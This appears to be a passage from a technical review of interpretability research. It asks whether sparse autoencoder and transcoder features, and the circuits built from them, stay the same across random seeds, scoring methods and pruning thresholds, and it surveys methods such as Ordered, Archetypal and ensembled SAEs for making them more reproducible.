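$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a match whose effect has the right direction but half the right size would barely pass.

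Twelve per cent of pairs passed in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 per cent in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement was not a coincidence. The setting with the least agreement had the most active features (552 for each part of an image, compared with 76 in the setting with the most agreement), but the settings also differed in other ways.

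Similar directions were often not enough. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a similarity above 0.7 for both their encoders and decoders, and 208 of them failed the test. A formula from the same study helps explain this. At the layer where the SAE operates, before the rest of the network has processed the change, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across the images, and $r$ is the overall strength of the match relative to the original. For any given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$.

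Two features with a direction similarity of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, about twice the limit, even if their activations are exactly proportional. To pass at this layer, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. Later layers could in principle reduce or increase the difference, but this measure correctly predicted the result of the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Under the 0.7 cut-off that many studies use, features therefore count as shared even when removing them has substantially different effects.

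Replacing a feature with several from the other SAE, rather than just one, hardly helped. In the setting with the most agreement, 1,790 single matches passed, compared with 1,795 combinations of up to eight features. Li succeeded in combining features from Pythia, but those combinations only had to reproduce directions, while the image features also had to be active in the right places. The Pythia score fell sharply once Li imposed a similar requirement.

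### Dictionaries trained in different ways

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs agreed less when trained on the model's output instead of its activations, even though the goal is to explain the output. They inserted an SAE into GPT-2 small and trained it to preserve the model's predictions, without requiring it to reconstruct the activation. It needed 28 active features on average, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE that preserved the predictions about equally well. But its features were quite different from seed to seed, while those of ordinary SAEs were similar.

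A likely reason is that many different activations lead to the same predictions, so this kind of training constrains the total effect but lets the activation itself vary. When Braun and colleagues also required activations in later layers to match the original ones, the features became similar across seeds again.

Two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. An ordinary transcoder recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers, learned a lookup table in the first layer and reproduced the output perfectly without using any second-layer features.

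The training loss favours such shortcuts because a feature that is already active can write to further layers with little extra penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. If the penalty depends on the length of the four vectors joined together, it is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4.

The same study compares ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on Gemma-2-2B, as the model predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the ordinary transcoders' graph, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds some memorised information. In the cross-layer graph, the important features connect mainly to features for individual tokens in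 the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

The researchers then changed the activations of the present-tense features, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder. This is some evidence for the grammatical explanation, but the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct. The two sets of transcoders also came from different projects, so their training may have differed in other ways.

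Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, report in a joint review that cross-layer transcoders generally score higher than ordinary ones on a measure of how much of the computation they capture. Such a score can't show which graph is right, because the cross-layer transcoder for the hand-built network was perfectly accurate but had the wrong mechanism.

The review also discusses how sparse features can change the description of a mechanism. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found hints of a similar difference in how GPT-2 completes the sentence about the dates of a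 war, this time with 1711 as the first year. Lindsey and colleagues note that some of the features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, which gives a more piecemeal picture than earlier work on the same behaviour. They suggest that combining graphs from many prompts might reveal the general pattern.

### Prompts that the circuit misses

Even with a single dictionary, a circuit that looks right on average can omit the feature that matters most on a particular prompt. An informal experiment on Gemma 2B used 5,000 prompts that asked for the first letter of a word beginning with E. The researchers scored each feature of one layer 5 SAE by how much it raised the logit of "E" above the average for the other letters. Two features had average scores about ten times as high as any other, so a small circuit would probably contain only those two.

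On about 20 per cent of the prompts, however, a different feature had the highest score. It was usually almost at right angles to both main features. Its cosine similarity with either one was above 0.025 in only 6 per cent of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all the features in the dictionary. A researcher who looked for directions close to the main features would therefore have missed nearly all of these top-scoring features.

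The experiment used gradient scores without checking them by ablation, and it assumed which features a circuit would keep instead of running a full circuit search. Still, the result fits the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues found, where a feature for a specific word fires in place of a general first-letter feature. If absorption is the cause, the missing features probably depend on the dictionary, and circuits from two SAEs could fail on different words, though no one seems to have tested this.

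Average faithfulness can hide the same problem. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines a circuit of about 1,000 nodes in Gemma-2 2B for sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Its average faithfulness was 0.83, but some individual scores were extreme because the formula divides by a very small number when the model has no clear preference between the verb forms. On prompts where the model strongly preferred the correct verb, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

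### How much goes through the error term

The features' total attribution can also differ between two SAEs if their reconstructions differ. Suppose one SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 1) exactly, while another produces (3, 0.5). The missing vector (0, 0.5) has only 2.5 per cent of the activation's squared length, but with the gradient (1, 2) it accounts for 1 of the 5 units of effect, or 20 per cent. A small reconstruction error can therefore be important for the behaviour.

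The errors can be essential when they accumulate across a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions, to compare a model's original predictions with those of a version that uses transcoders. With the error terms included, the divergence was 0.0014, as expected. Without them it was 47, so the features alone gave almost unrelated predictions. The test used only ten samples, but Lindsey and colleagues also report that error terms are often too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

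The size of the error may depend on the type of dictionary, but studies disagree about which type is more accurate. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release reports that transcoders did worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Part of the error's effect may pass through features later in the model. In the Gemma agreement circuit, removing the error terms from the residual stream destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of features in the later middle layers repaired it completely. In the graph for this task, an error term in layer 17 has a strong direct influence on a feature for plural subjects in layer 18. A researcher who traces that feature backwards therefore reaches computation that the dictionary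 does not explain. One hypothesis in the same study is that the errors contain intermediate features that the model builds over several layers, but the experiments do not confirm it.

The error term also changes when researchers intervene on features, although they often treat it as constant. In the public TopK pairs, Li looked at the features that became active or inactive after an ablation in the previous layer. Together, these features implied a change in the activation typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one, and a change in the error term cancelled the excess.

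Li then used the predicted feature changes to estimate how an ablation would affect Pythia-70M's preference for the correct verb, keeping the error term fixed. Reselecting the active features had made the feature predictions much more accurate, but it made the output predictions worse. Their average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

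## With one dictionary fixed, are feature circuits more stable than head and neuron circuits?

Researchers who use the same published SAE start from the same features, so they can compare feature circuits fairly with head and neuron circuits. If neuron scores change from prompt to prompt because of superposition, circuits built from a shared dictionary should change less than neuron circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B.

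### Recurrence from prompt to prompt

They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in the prompt (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts.

Their main scoring method was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which here averages the gradient over five points between the prompt and a corrupted version. The circuit $C_i$ for prompt $i$ contains the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of the $n$ prompt circuits, and the recurring share is

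$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}. Only a and b appear in at least half of the circuits. They make up half of each of the first two circuits and a quarter of the third, so the recurring share averages about 42 per cent.

Li and Subramani also removed each task circuit by setting its units to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when the circuits of the other five tasks are removed. A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit matters about as much to the task as the other circuits do.

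Most of their study compares heads and MLP blocks with neurons in five models. For Gemma-2-2B, they also included features from 26 Gemma Scope SAEs, one for the residual stream after each layer. Each SAE has about 16,000 features. They kept the error terms fixed, as in earlier feature circuits.

| Unit | Number in the model | Recurring share | Mean specificity gap (share of normal accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
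| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |

On average, features recurred nearly twice as much as neurons, but most of the difference comes from addition, where the recurring share was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Over the other five tasks, the share averaged about 12.6 per cent for features and 10.5 per cent for neurons. When Li and Subramani required a unit to appear in three quarters of the prompt circuits, the recurring share for features was no higher than 8.4 per cent on any task. They also tried dictionaries four times as wide on three tasks. The share was slightly lower on addition and about the same on the other two, so the result does not seem to depend much on dictionary width.

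Feature and neuron circuits were about equally specific to their tasks. With either unit, removing the addition circuit eliminated the model's accuracy at addition, and removing the circuit for CopyColors or either ARC task reduced accuracy on that task by 55 to 72 per cent. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent. On the remaining two tasks, logic and indirect object identification, there was no gap between removing the task's own circuit and removing another task's, with any unit. The model was already close to guessing on the logic task, so removing a circuit could hardly lower its accuracy.

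The result for indirect object identification needs another explanation, since the model got every prompt right. It still got every prompt right after Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across prompts. When they instead removed each prompt's own circuit, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, so the probability itself fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The comparison is uneven, because each prompt's own circuit has over a thousand features, compared with 256 recurring ones. But if they are right, the recurring features don't explain the answer, and someone would still have to compare the varying features across prompts to find the general rule.

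The high recurrence of heads and MLP blocks is also less informative than it looks. A circuit for one prompt has 24 places, and MLP blocks fill an average of 20 to 24 of them, depending on the task, but the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Choosing 24 of the 26 at random for every prompt would put each block in about 92 per cent of the circuits and make the recurring share 100 per cent. These circuits mostly show that the model uses its MLP blocks, which it does on every task, so the specificity gap is zero.

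### Why a recurring circuit can have rivals

The recurring share measures consistency across inputs, not uniqueness. Li and Subramani rank the units and take the highest, without searching for a second circuit that would work as well. The same heads and MLP blocks can therefore recur on almost every prompt, even though Chen and colleagues found pairs of working circuits in GPT-2 small that share few edges.

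In the earlier example, six edges with contributions of 0.9, 1.4, 1.7, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.3 formed two separate circuits with equal totals. If the contributions are the same on every prompt, a procedure that picks the top three edges will always return those that contribute 2.3, 1.7 and 1.4. The recurring share is then 100 per cent, but the procedure never returns either of the two circuits with equal totals.

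Li and Subramani compare sets of heads and blocks, whereas Chen and colleagues compare the connections between them. Two circuits can share most of their heads and blocks but connect them differently. Li and Subramani also test a circuit by removing it from the intact model, whereas Chen and colleagues run it with everything else set to zero. A set of blocks that the model needs for a task may contain many smaller sets of connections, each of which can do the task alone.

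The network may work differently on different prompts, so low recurrence does not imply rival circuits either. But the low recurring share for features counts against the hope that features would give one circuit for a whole task.

### Are feature circuits really ten times smaller?

In Gemma-2-2B, the average task circuit had 226 features when built from features and 2,242 neurons when built from neurons. Removing either circuit had a similar effect on most tasks. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were as small as feature circuits, but the two results may not conflict, because the studies choose circuit size in different ways.

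Li and Subramani take a fixed percentage of the units. For neurons, 10 per cent is about 24,000 per prompt. For features, they take 10 per cent of those whose activation differs between the prompt and its corrupted version, because all the others score zero. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features differ, so a prompt's feature circuit has roughly 1,070 to 3,110 units. The neuron circuits are therefore 8 to 22 times larger even before selecting the units that recur across prompts, and the tenfold gap between the task circuits falls within that range. Showing that the task really needs ten times as many neurons as features would require shrinking both kinds of circuit until their effects weakened by the same amount.

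Arora and colleagues make this kind of comparison by adding units in order of score and comparing the sizes at which different types of unit do equally well in the two ablation tests. This is how they got about 200 neurons for verb agreement. The method is a fairer test of size, although it covers only four simple sentence patterns with 40 test pairs each. It also slightly favours the SAEs, because an error term can enter the circuit as one node even though it is a whole vector that no feature explains.

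The result depends on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. The gap closed only when Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), which improved the neuron circuits more than the SAE circuits. A comparison using one scoring method may therefore partly reflect how well that method suits each type of unit.

Neurons and features can also lead to similar explanations. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. The groups matched those in an earlier attribution graph of a different model, which used cross-layer transcoder features. When the researchers changed the activations of the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals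 of other states, as the explanation predicts. However, they chose the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, already knowing the earlier groups. The match shows that both kinds of unit can support this explanation, but the other 234 neurons might support a different one.

### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons work as well as features, researchers could build circuits from neurons and avoid depending on a dictionary's random seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives another reason to consider neurons, since it found that many reproducible transcoder features match single neurons.

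The study examines models in which each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the block's input. A neuron's strong positive activations come mainly from one input direction and its strong negative activations from another, so the study treats each neuron as two possible features. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

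The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder:

| Transcoder size | Shared features | Shared neuron features | Other shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) | 3,400 |
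| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) | 11,500 |

Even with a million features, the two transcoders shared only about 22,000, close to the 20,480 that the layer's neurons provide if each sign is counted separately. The researchers therefore expect little benefit from making transcoders wider.

The last column supports a more favourable view of transcoders. The number of shared features that match no neuron grew fivefold from the smallest transcoder to the largest. A researcher who used only neurons would miss these features, although they make up only about 1 per cent of the largest dictionary.

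The study's results also help explain why the remaining features vary. In a TopK transcoder, features that matched no neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions (median similarity 0.48), while neuron features moved almost entirely away from theirs. Runs with different starting directions will therefore end with different features among those that match no neuron.

The paper also compares how the transcoder and the original MLP block respond to small changes in their input. A matrix called the Jacobian describes each response, and a similarity of 1 would mean that the two matrices are proportional. For a public Gemma Scope transcoder on layer 22, the similarity was about 0.3, which is a poor match. The neuron features alone gave about the same figure, and all the other features together gave only about 0.05, so the neuron features account for nearly all of the similarity.

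These results vary by transcoder type and by layer. JumpReLU transcoders also have a substantial number of features that recur across seeds without matching a neuron, and the study does not describe them. Neuron features are much rarer in the first half of the network, so switching to neurons would help less for a circuit that starts with the words of the prompt.

Neurons are also worse than transcoder features at representing some specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Gemma 3 4B also represented the colour red using three neurons that each had several meanings, while some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner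 "red". All researchers using neurons have the same units, but they may need to work out which combinations of neurons have a meaning, and that could reintroduce the choices that a dictionary automates.

### Same features, different scores

Researchers who use the same units can still disagree about how important each one is. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP, which takes its gradients from an altered version of the network. This version gives the same output but treats attention patterns and parts of the non-linear functions as constants when computing gradients.

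A small example shows how this can change a circuit. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is

$$g\,\sigma(g)\,v,$$

where $g$ and $v$ are the two numbers that it computes from its input, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Suppose one feature sets $g$ to 2 and another sets $v$ to 1. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the activation is 1.76. Integrated gradients, which raises both numbers from zero together, gives 0.98 to the first feature and 0.78 to the second. RelP treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant and divides the product equally, so each feature gets 0.88. The total is the same, but with a cut-off of 0.85 the circuit has one feature under the first method and two under the second.

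Across Li and Subramani's five models, EAP-IG and RelP scores for heads and MLP blocks on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons, whereas EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks for two *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for indirect object identification was mostly MLP blocks (95 per cent) with EAP-IG but mostly attention heads (81 per cent) with RelP.

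The two methods' recurring shares had a correlation of 0.92 across tasks and types of unit, and features behaved much like neurons with both methods. But they could each give a recurring share of 20 per cent while selecting different features. Li and Subramani report how much the two methods' circuits overlap for heads, blocks and neurons, but not for features, so it is unclear whether they overlap more when the units are features.

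Both methods estimate the effect of patching a unit, so some of their disagreement is error that a researcher could correct by patching the disputed units and measuring the effect directly. This would take many runs for a whole dictionary but far fewer for only the disputed features. RelP takes gradients only at the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages them over points between that prompt and the original. If the effect of patching depends on which prompt the model is running, both scores can be correct, but for different experiments.

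A feature's score also depends on the baseline its activation is compared with. Suppose a feature for the end of a subject has an activation of 2 after both "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the gradient along it is 0.5. Its score is 0 if the baseline is its activation on the other prompt, since the two are equal, and 1 if the baseline is zero. The first score helps explain why the model prefers "is" to "are", and the second can help explain why it expects a verb at all, so they don't conflict as long as the researchers state the baseline. Arora and colleagues tried both baselines, and small circuits of neurons worked well with either.

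The value that replaces a removed unit seems to matter less. Li and Subramani checked this for heads, blocks and neurons by using average activations instead of zeros. The new accuracy losses correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons. The neuron circuits became somewhat more specific, with an average gap of 36.1 percentage points instead of 29.4.

The choice of prompts can change a circuit for the same task. Chen and colleagues used EAP, a simpler method that estimates each edge's effect from a single gradient, and changed only the names in their indirect object prompts. The circuits differed, and they overlapped less the more edges the researchers kept. A feature circuit might change for a good reason in this test, since some features may represent particular names. Whether that counts as a different explanation depends on whether the aim is to explain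 how the model handles particular names, such as Anna and Tom, or names in general.

### Varying the threshold

After choosing the features and scores, a researcher still has to decide which connections to keep. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much this decision matters for attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders, using 50 short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B.

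For each prompt, Parekh built one graph and pruned it with nine pairs of thresholds to get nine circuits. In each pair, one threshold sets the share of total influence that the remaining nodes must account for, and the other sets the share for the edges. An edge's stability score is the fraction of the nine circuits that contain it, and the consensus circuit consists of the edges in all nine.

The consensus is informative only if the node and edge thresholds change in opposite directions. If a stricter setting always kept a subset of what a looser one kept, the consensus would be the strictest circuit. Parekh therefore included settings such as (0.6, 0.99), which keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, and (0.9, 0.95), which keeps more nodes but prunes more of their edges.

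Pairs of circuits had an average overlap of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. This is low, given that the dictionary, the prompt and the scores were identical. However, overlap also falls when circuits differ only in size. A circuit of 100 edges that lies entirely within one of 300 has an overlap of 0.33 with it, even though it is just a shorter version of the same explanation. The average alone therefore doesn't show how many of Parekh's circuits conflict rather than just differ in size.

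The consensus was about one-fortieth the size of the set of all edges that appeared in any circuit. To test whether it affected the model's output, Parekh copied the activations of its nodes from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different answer. Across 20 prompts, this moved the output towards the first prompt's answer 57 per cent as far as copying every node from any of the circuits did. Copying an equal number of random nodes moved it 20 per cent as far. The consensus therefore contains important features but leaves out a good deal of the effect.

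Another measure gives weaker support. Parekh calculated the consensus edges' share of the total absolute edge weight in the whole graph. The share was about 81 per cent for Gemma and 89 per cent for Llama, but on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts the consensus edges had no more total weight than the same number of edges chosen at random from the pruned circuits.

*CIRCUS* varied only the two thresholds in its experiments. It used one graph for each prompt and counted an edge as strict consensus only if it appeared in every circuit. Its stability scores therefore cannot show whether an edge would survive a different scoring method, baseline or dictionary. Parekh describes the method more broadly in a separate post, *The Parliament in the Model*, where the attribution method and example prompts also vary and strict consensus means appearing in more than half of the runs.

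An edge can also survive every threshold simply because its score is high. In a larger test with 25 settings, edges that appeared in all the circuits had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that appeared in only one. The consensus is therefore a reasonable summary of one attribution graph, but it does not rule out a different set of edges with the same effect.

### Different sets of features with the same effect

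Chen and colleagues assume that contributions add up when they argue that some circuits must match by coincidence. In an attribution graph, this holds exactly for the direct inputs to a single target on one prompt.

Replacing heads with features does not prevent different circuits from having the same total effect on the output. Suppose 100 active features contribute directly to the difference between two logits, each by between $-1$ and $1$. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible circuits of 20 features, but their total contributions, rounded to the nearest 0.001, can take at most 40,001 values. On average, more than $10^{16}$ circuits therefore share each value.

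The larger number of features also lets the counting argument cover more prompts. About $10^{474}$ circuits of 226 features, the average size in Li and Subramani's study, can be drawn from 10,700 candidates, the fewest features scored on any prompt. If each prompt has one output, and two circuits match when their outputs differ by no more than a single feature's largest possible contribution, the argument guarantees a matching pair for up to about 178 prompts. For the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, the same calculation guarantees one for only up to about 21.

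This second calculation is less reliable than the first because the effects of features in different layers do not simply add up. An early feature may act mainly through later ones, so a sum that includes both would count the same effect twice. Removing an early feature can also switch later features on or off. Many of the matching circuits would also be uninteresting, since they could differ only in features that have almost no effect.

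As with heads, two circuits that match each other need not match the whole model. The number of small circuits that match the model depends on how evenly the features contribute. If eight features contribute 5, 3, 1 and five lots of 0.2, the total is 10, and only one set of three features reaches 9. If ten features contribute 1 each, any nine of them reach 9, giving ten equally good circuits. Features would reduce the number of equally good circuits if they concentrated a behaviour in a few large contributions where neurons had spread it over many small ones.

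The standard for a good circuit matters as much as the distribution. Suppose five features contribute 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 to an output, for a total of 3. The first feature alone gives 3, and so do the second and third together, so two circuits with no features in common both reproduce the output exactly.

Neither would pass a rule that asks for a large share of the absolute contributions, because each accounts for only 3 out of 9. In general, if two circuits each keep a fraction $q$ of the total absolute contribution, the features they share must account for at least

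$$2q - 1$$

of it. With $q = 0.8$, that is 60 per cent. Circuits that meet this standard can't be almost completely different, as long as they use the same dictionary and the same scores.

The bound follows from arithmetic, so it holds equally well for heads and neurons. It depends on requiring a circuit to include the features that suppress an answer as well as those that promote it. This requirement is well motivated, because removing the feature that contributes −2 would raise the output by 2, and an explanation that omits the feature would not predict that. But a researcher who requires only that a circuit produce the right answer can still find rival circuits. None of these studies repeated, with features, Chen and colleagues' search for low-overlap circuits, which would show how different such rivals can be in a real model.

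## Can dictionaries be made reproducible, and would that make them right?

Researchers have tried to make SAEs more reproducible by restricting the dictionaries that training can produce, or by combining several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, pooled stable features. Some of these methods greatly increase agreement between seeds. But a training procedure can produce the same wrong dictionary every time, so agreement alone doesn't show that the network uses those features.

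### Putting the features in order

The loss of an ordinary SAE stays the same if one shuffles its features. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the features a fixed order. Their Ordered SAE has to rebuild each activation from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on. Leaving out the constant, the loss is a weighted average over all these cases:

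$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p(\ell)\;\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert h - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight on the case that keeps the first $\ell$ features. Training therefore favours putting the most useful features first.

Renumbering an SAE's features doesn't change the explanations they give, so Ordered SAEs help only if they also learn different features. They did in a test on artificial data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, some much more common than others. The average similarity between learned and true features rose from 0.479 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.814. The similarity between runs with different seeds rose less, from 0.572 to 0.664, and the reconstruction error fell by more than two thirds. In a second artificial test, however, Ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as TopK SAEs and had a higher error.

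The gains on language models were smaller. On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues compared Ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which use only a few cut-off points instead of one after every feature. The Ordered SAEs' early features were more stable, but their full dictionary of 4,096 features was less stable, and their reconstruction was slightly worse.

Part of the agreement can also come from sharing a random seed. When two Ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M started from the same seed but trained on different text, their features had an average similarity of about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the later features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

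### Tying features to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each feature direction out of real activations. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters and write feature $i$ as a weighted average of the cluster centres $c_j$, plus a small correction $\lambda_i$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

On the image model DINOv2, this raised the average similarity between seeds from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927. The share of variance explained fell only slightly, from 89.5 to 89.3 per cent. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, was just as stable but explained only 55.5 per cent.

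The reason the method works is less clear. Fel and colleagues say that the constraint keeps features from pointing in directions unrelated to the data. But they also standardised the activations, which normally gives them an average of zero. The cluster centres then surround zero, so weighted averages of them can point in any direction the centres span. Some of these averages are short, but a larger feature activation can make up for that. The constraint may therefore rule out few directions, if any.

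The starting point may matter more. In their published pseudocode, the cluster centres stay fixed and each feature starts as a copy of one centre, in the same order whatever the seed. Runs that share the centres would start from the same dictionary. Cluster centres are easier to justify as a starting point than random directions, but clustering differently could lead to a different dictionary.

The features also became more alike. Their reported stable rank, a measure of how evenly their directions spread out, fell from 141.6 for the TopK SAE to 5.9. A single direction therefore accounts for about 17 per cent of their total squared length, up from 0.7 per cent. This can make even unrelated features from two runs look somewhat similar, but the effect is too small to explain a similarity of 0.927.

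### Changing the encoder and the dictionary

Nelson and colleagues designed their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, to come closer to the conditions of their theorem. They made three changes to a TopK SAE:

- Activations can be negative, so the dictionary no longer needs separate features for opposite directions. The SAE keeps the $k$ entries that are largest in absolute value.
- A penalty discourages overlap between directions that are likely to be active together.
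- In one version, the encoder works in five steps and can correct its code at each step, instead of computing it all at once.

They added these changes one at a time on Pythia-160M. The third column of the table gives estimates, based on their overlap scores, of how many active features two seeds share on the same input.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Shared active features (of 40) | Similarity of directions |
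|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 23 | 0.813 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 31 | 0.873 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 28 | 0.858 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 22 | 0.797 |

Allowing negative activations produced most of the improvement but slightly increased the error. Adding the penalty reduced agreement on Pythia, although it increased the overlap between active features on DINOv2.

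The five-step encoder gave the most surprising result. It had lower error and less overlap between directions than the TopK SAE, both of which should help according to the theorem, yet its dictionaries were slightly less similar across seeds. On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, the same design had almost no error, and training with two seeds produced nearly identical dictionaries (a similarity of 0.999). Nelson and colleagues attribute the gap to optimisation, meaning that training on real activations reaches different solutions even when the SAE could represent a better one.

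### Averaging over several SAEs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, accept that different seeds produce different dictionaries and combine them. Their simplest method trains $J$ SAEs from different seeds and averages the reconstructions, which is the same as joining the dictionaries into one and dividing every activation by $J$. In boosting, their second method, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed, so the combined dictionary has fewer duplicates. They report that ensembles can be more stable and reconstruct better than a single SAE with the same total number of features. However, ensembling requires training several SAEs, and more features are active on each input than in any one of them.

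An average doesn't decide between rival codes. In the earlier example, the activation (2, 1) could be $2a + b$ or $a + \sqrt{2}\,c$. If half the SAEs use the first code and half the second, the ensemble gives

$$1.5a + 0.5b + 0.71c.$$

This average also reconstructs the activation exactly, but it has three active features instead of two and matches neither code. With enough SAEs, two researchers would get nearly the same average and so nearly the same attributions. But those attributions would reflect what SAE training tends to produce, and the network might not use $a$, $b$ and $c$ as three separate variables.

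### Choosing the concepts before training

A more radical option is to fix the features first and train the language model to use them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs built this way. The company extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens.

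The model has a concept module just before it calculates its output scores. In simplified form, the module writes the final vector as $\sum_i c_i e_i + u$, where $c_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $e_i$ is its direction and $u$ is the part that no named concept covers. The logit of token $y$, with output weights $w_y$, is then

$$\sum_i c_i\,(e_i \cdot w_y) + u \cdot w_y.$$

Each concept's contribution to the logit is therefore exact, and every training run has the same list of concepts. Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

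This removes the choice of dictionary at the last step, and the named concepts affect the output because the model has to use them. But two runs could still give the same concept different weights or leave different information in $u$. They could also detect the concept in different ways, since the layers before the module are an ordinary transformer. If another company compiled a different library, a model trained with it would have different explanations. The method also can't explain a network already trained without the library.

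### Agreeing on the same mistakes

If two runs find different features, they can't both have found the network's true ones. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement as a minimum requirement, and say that meeting their conditions doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features.

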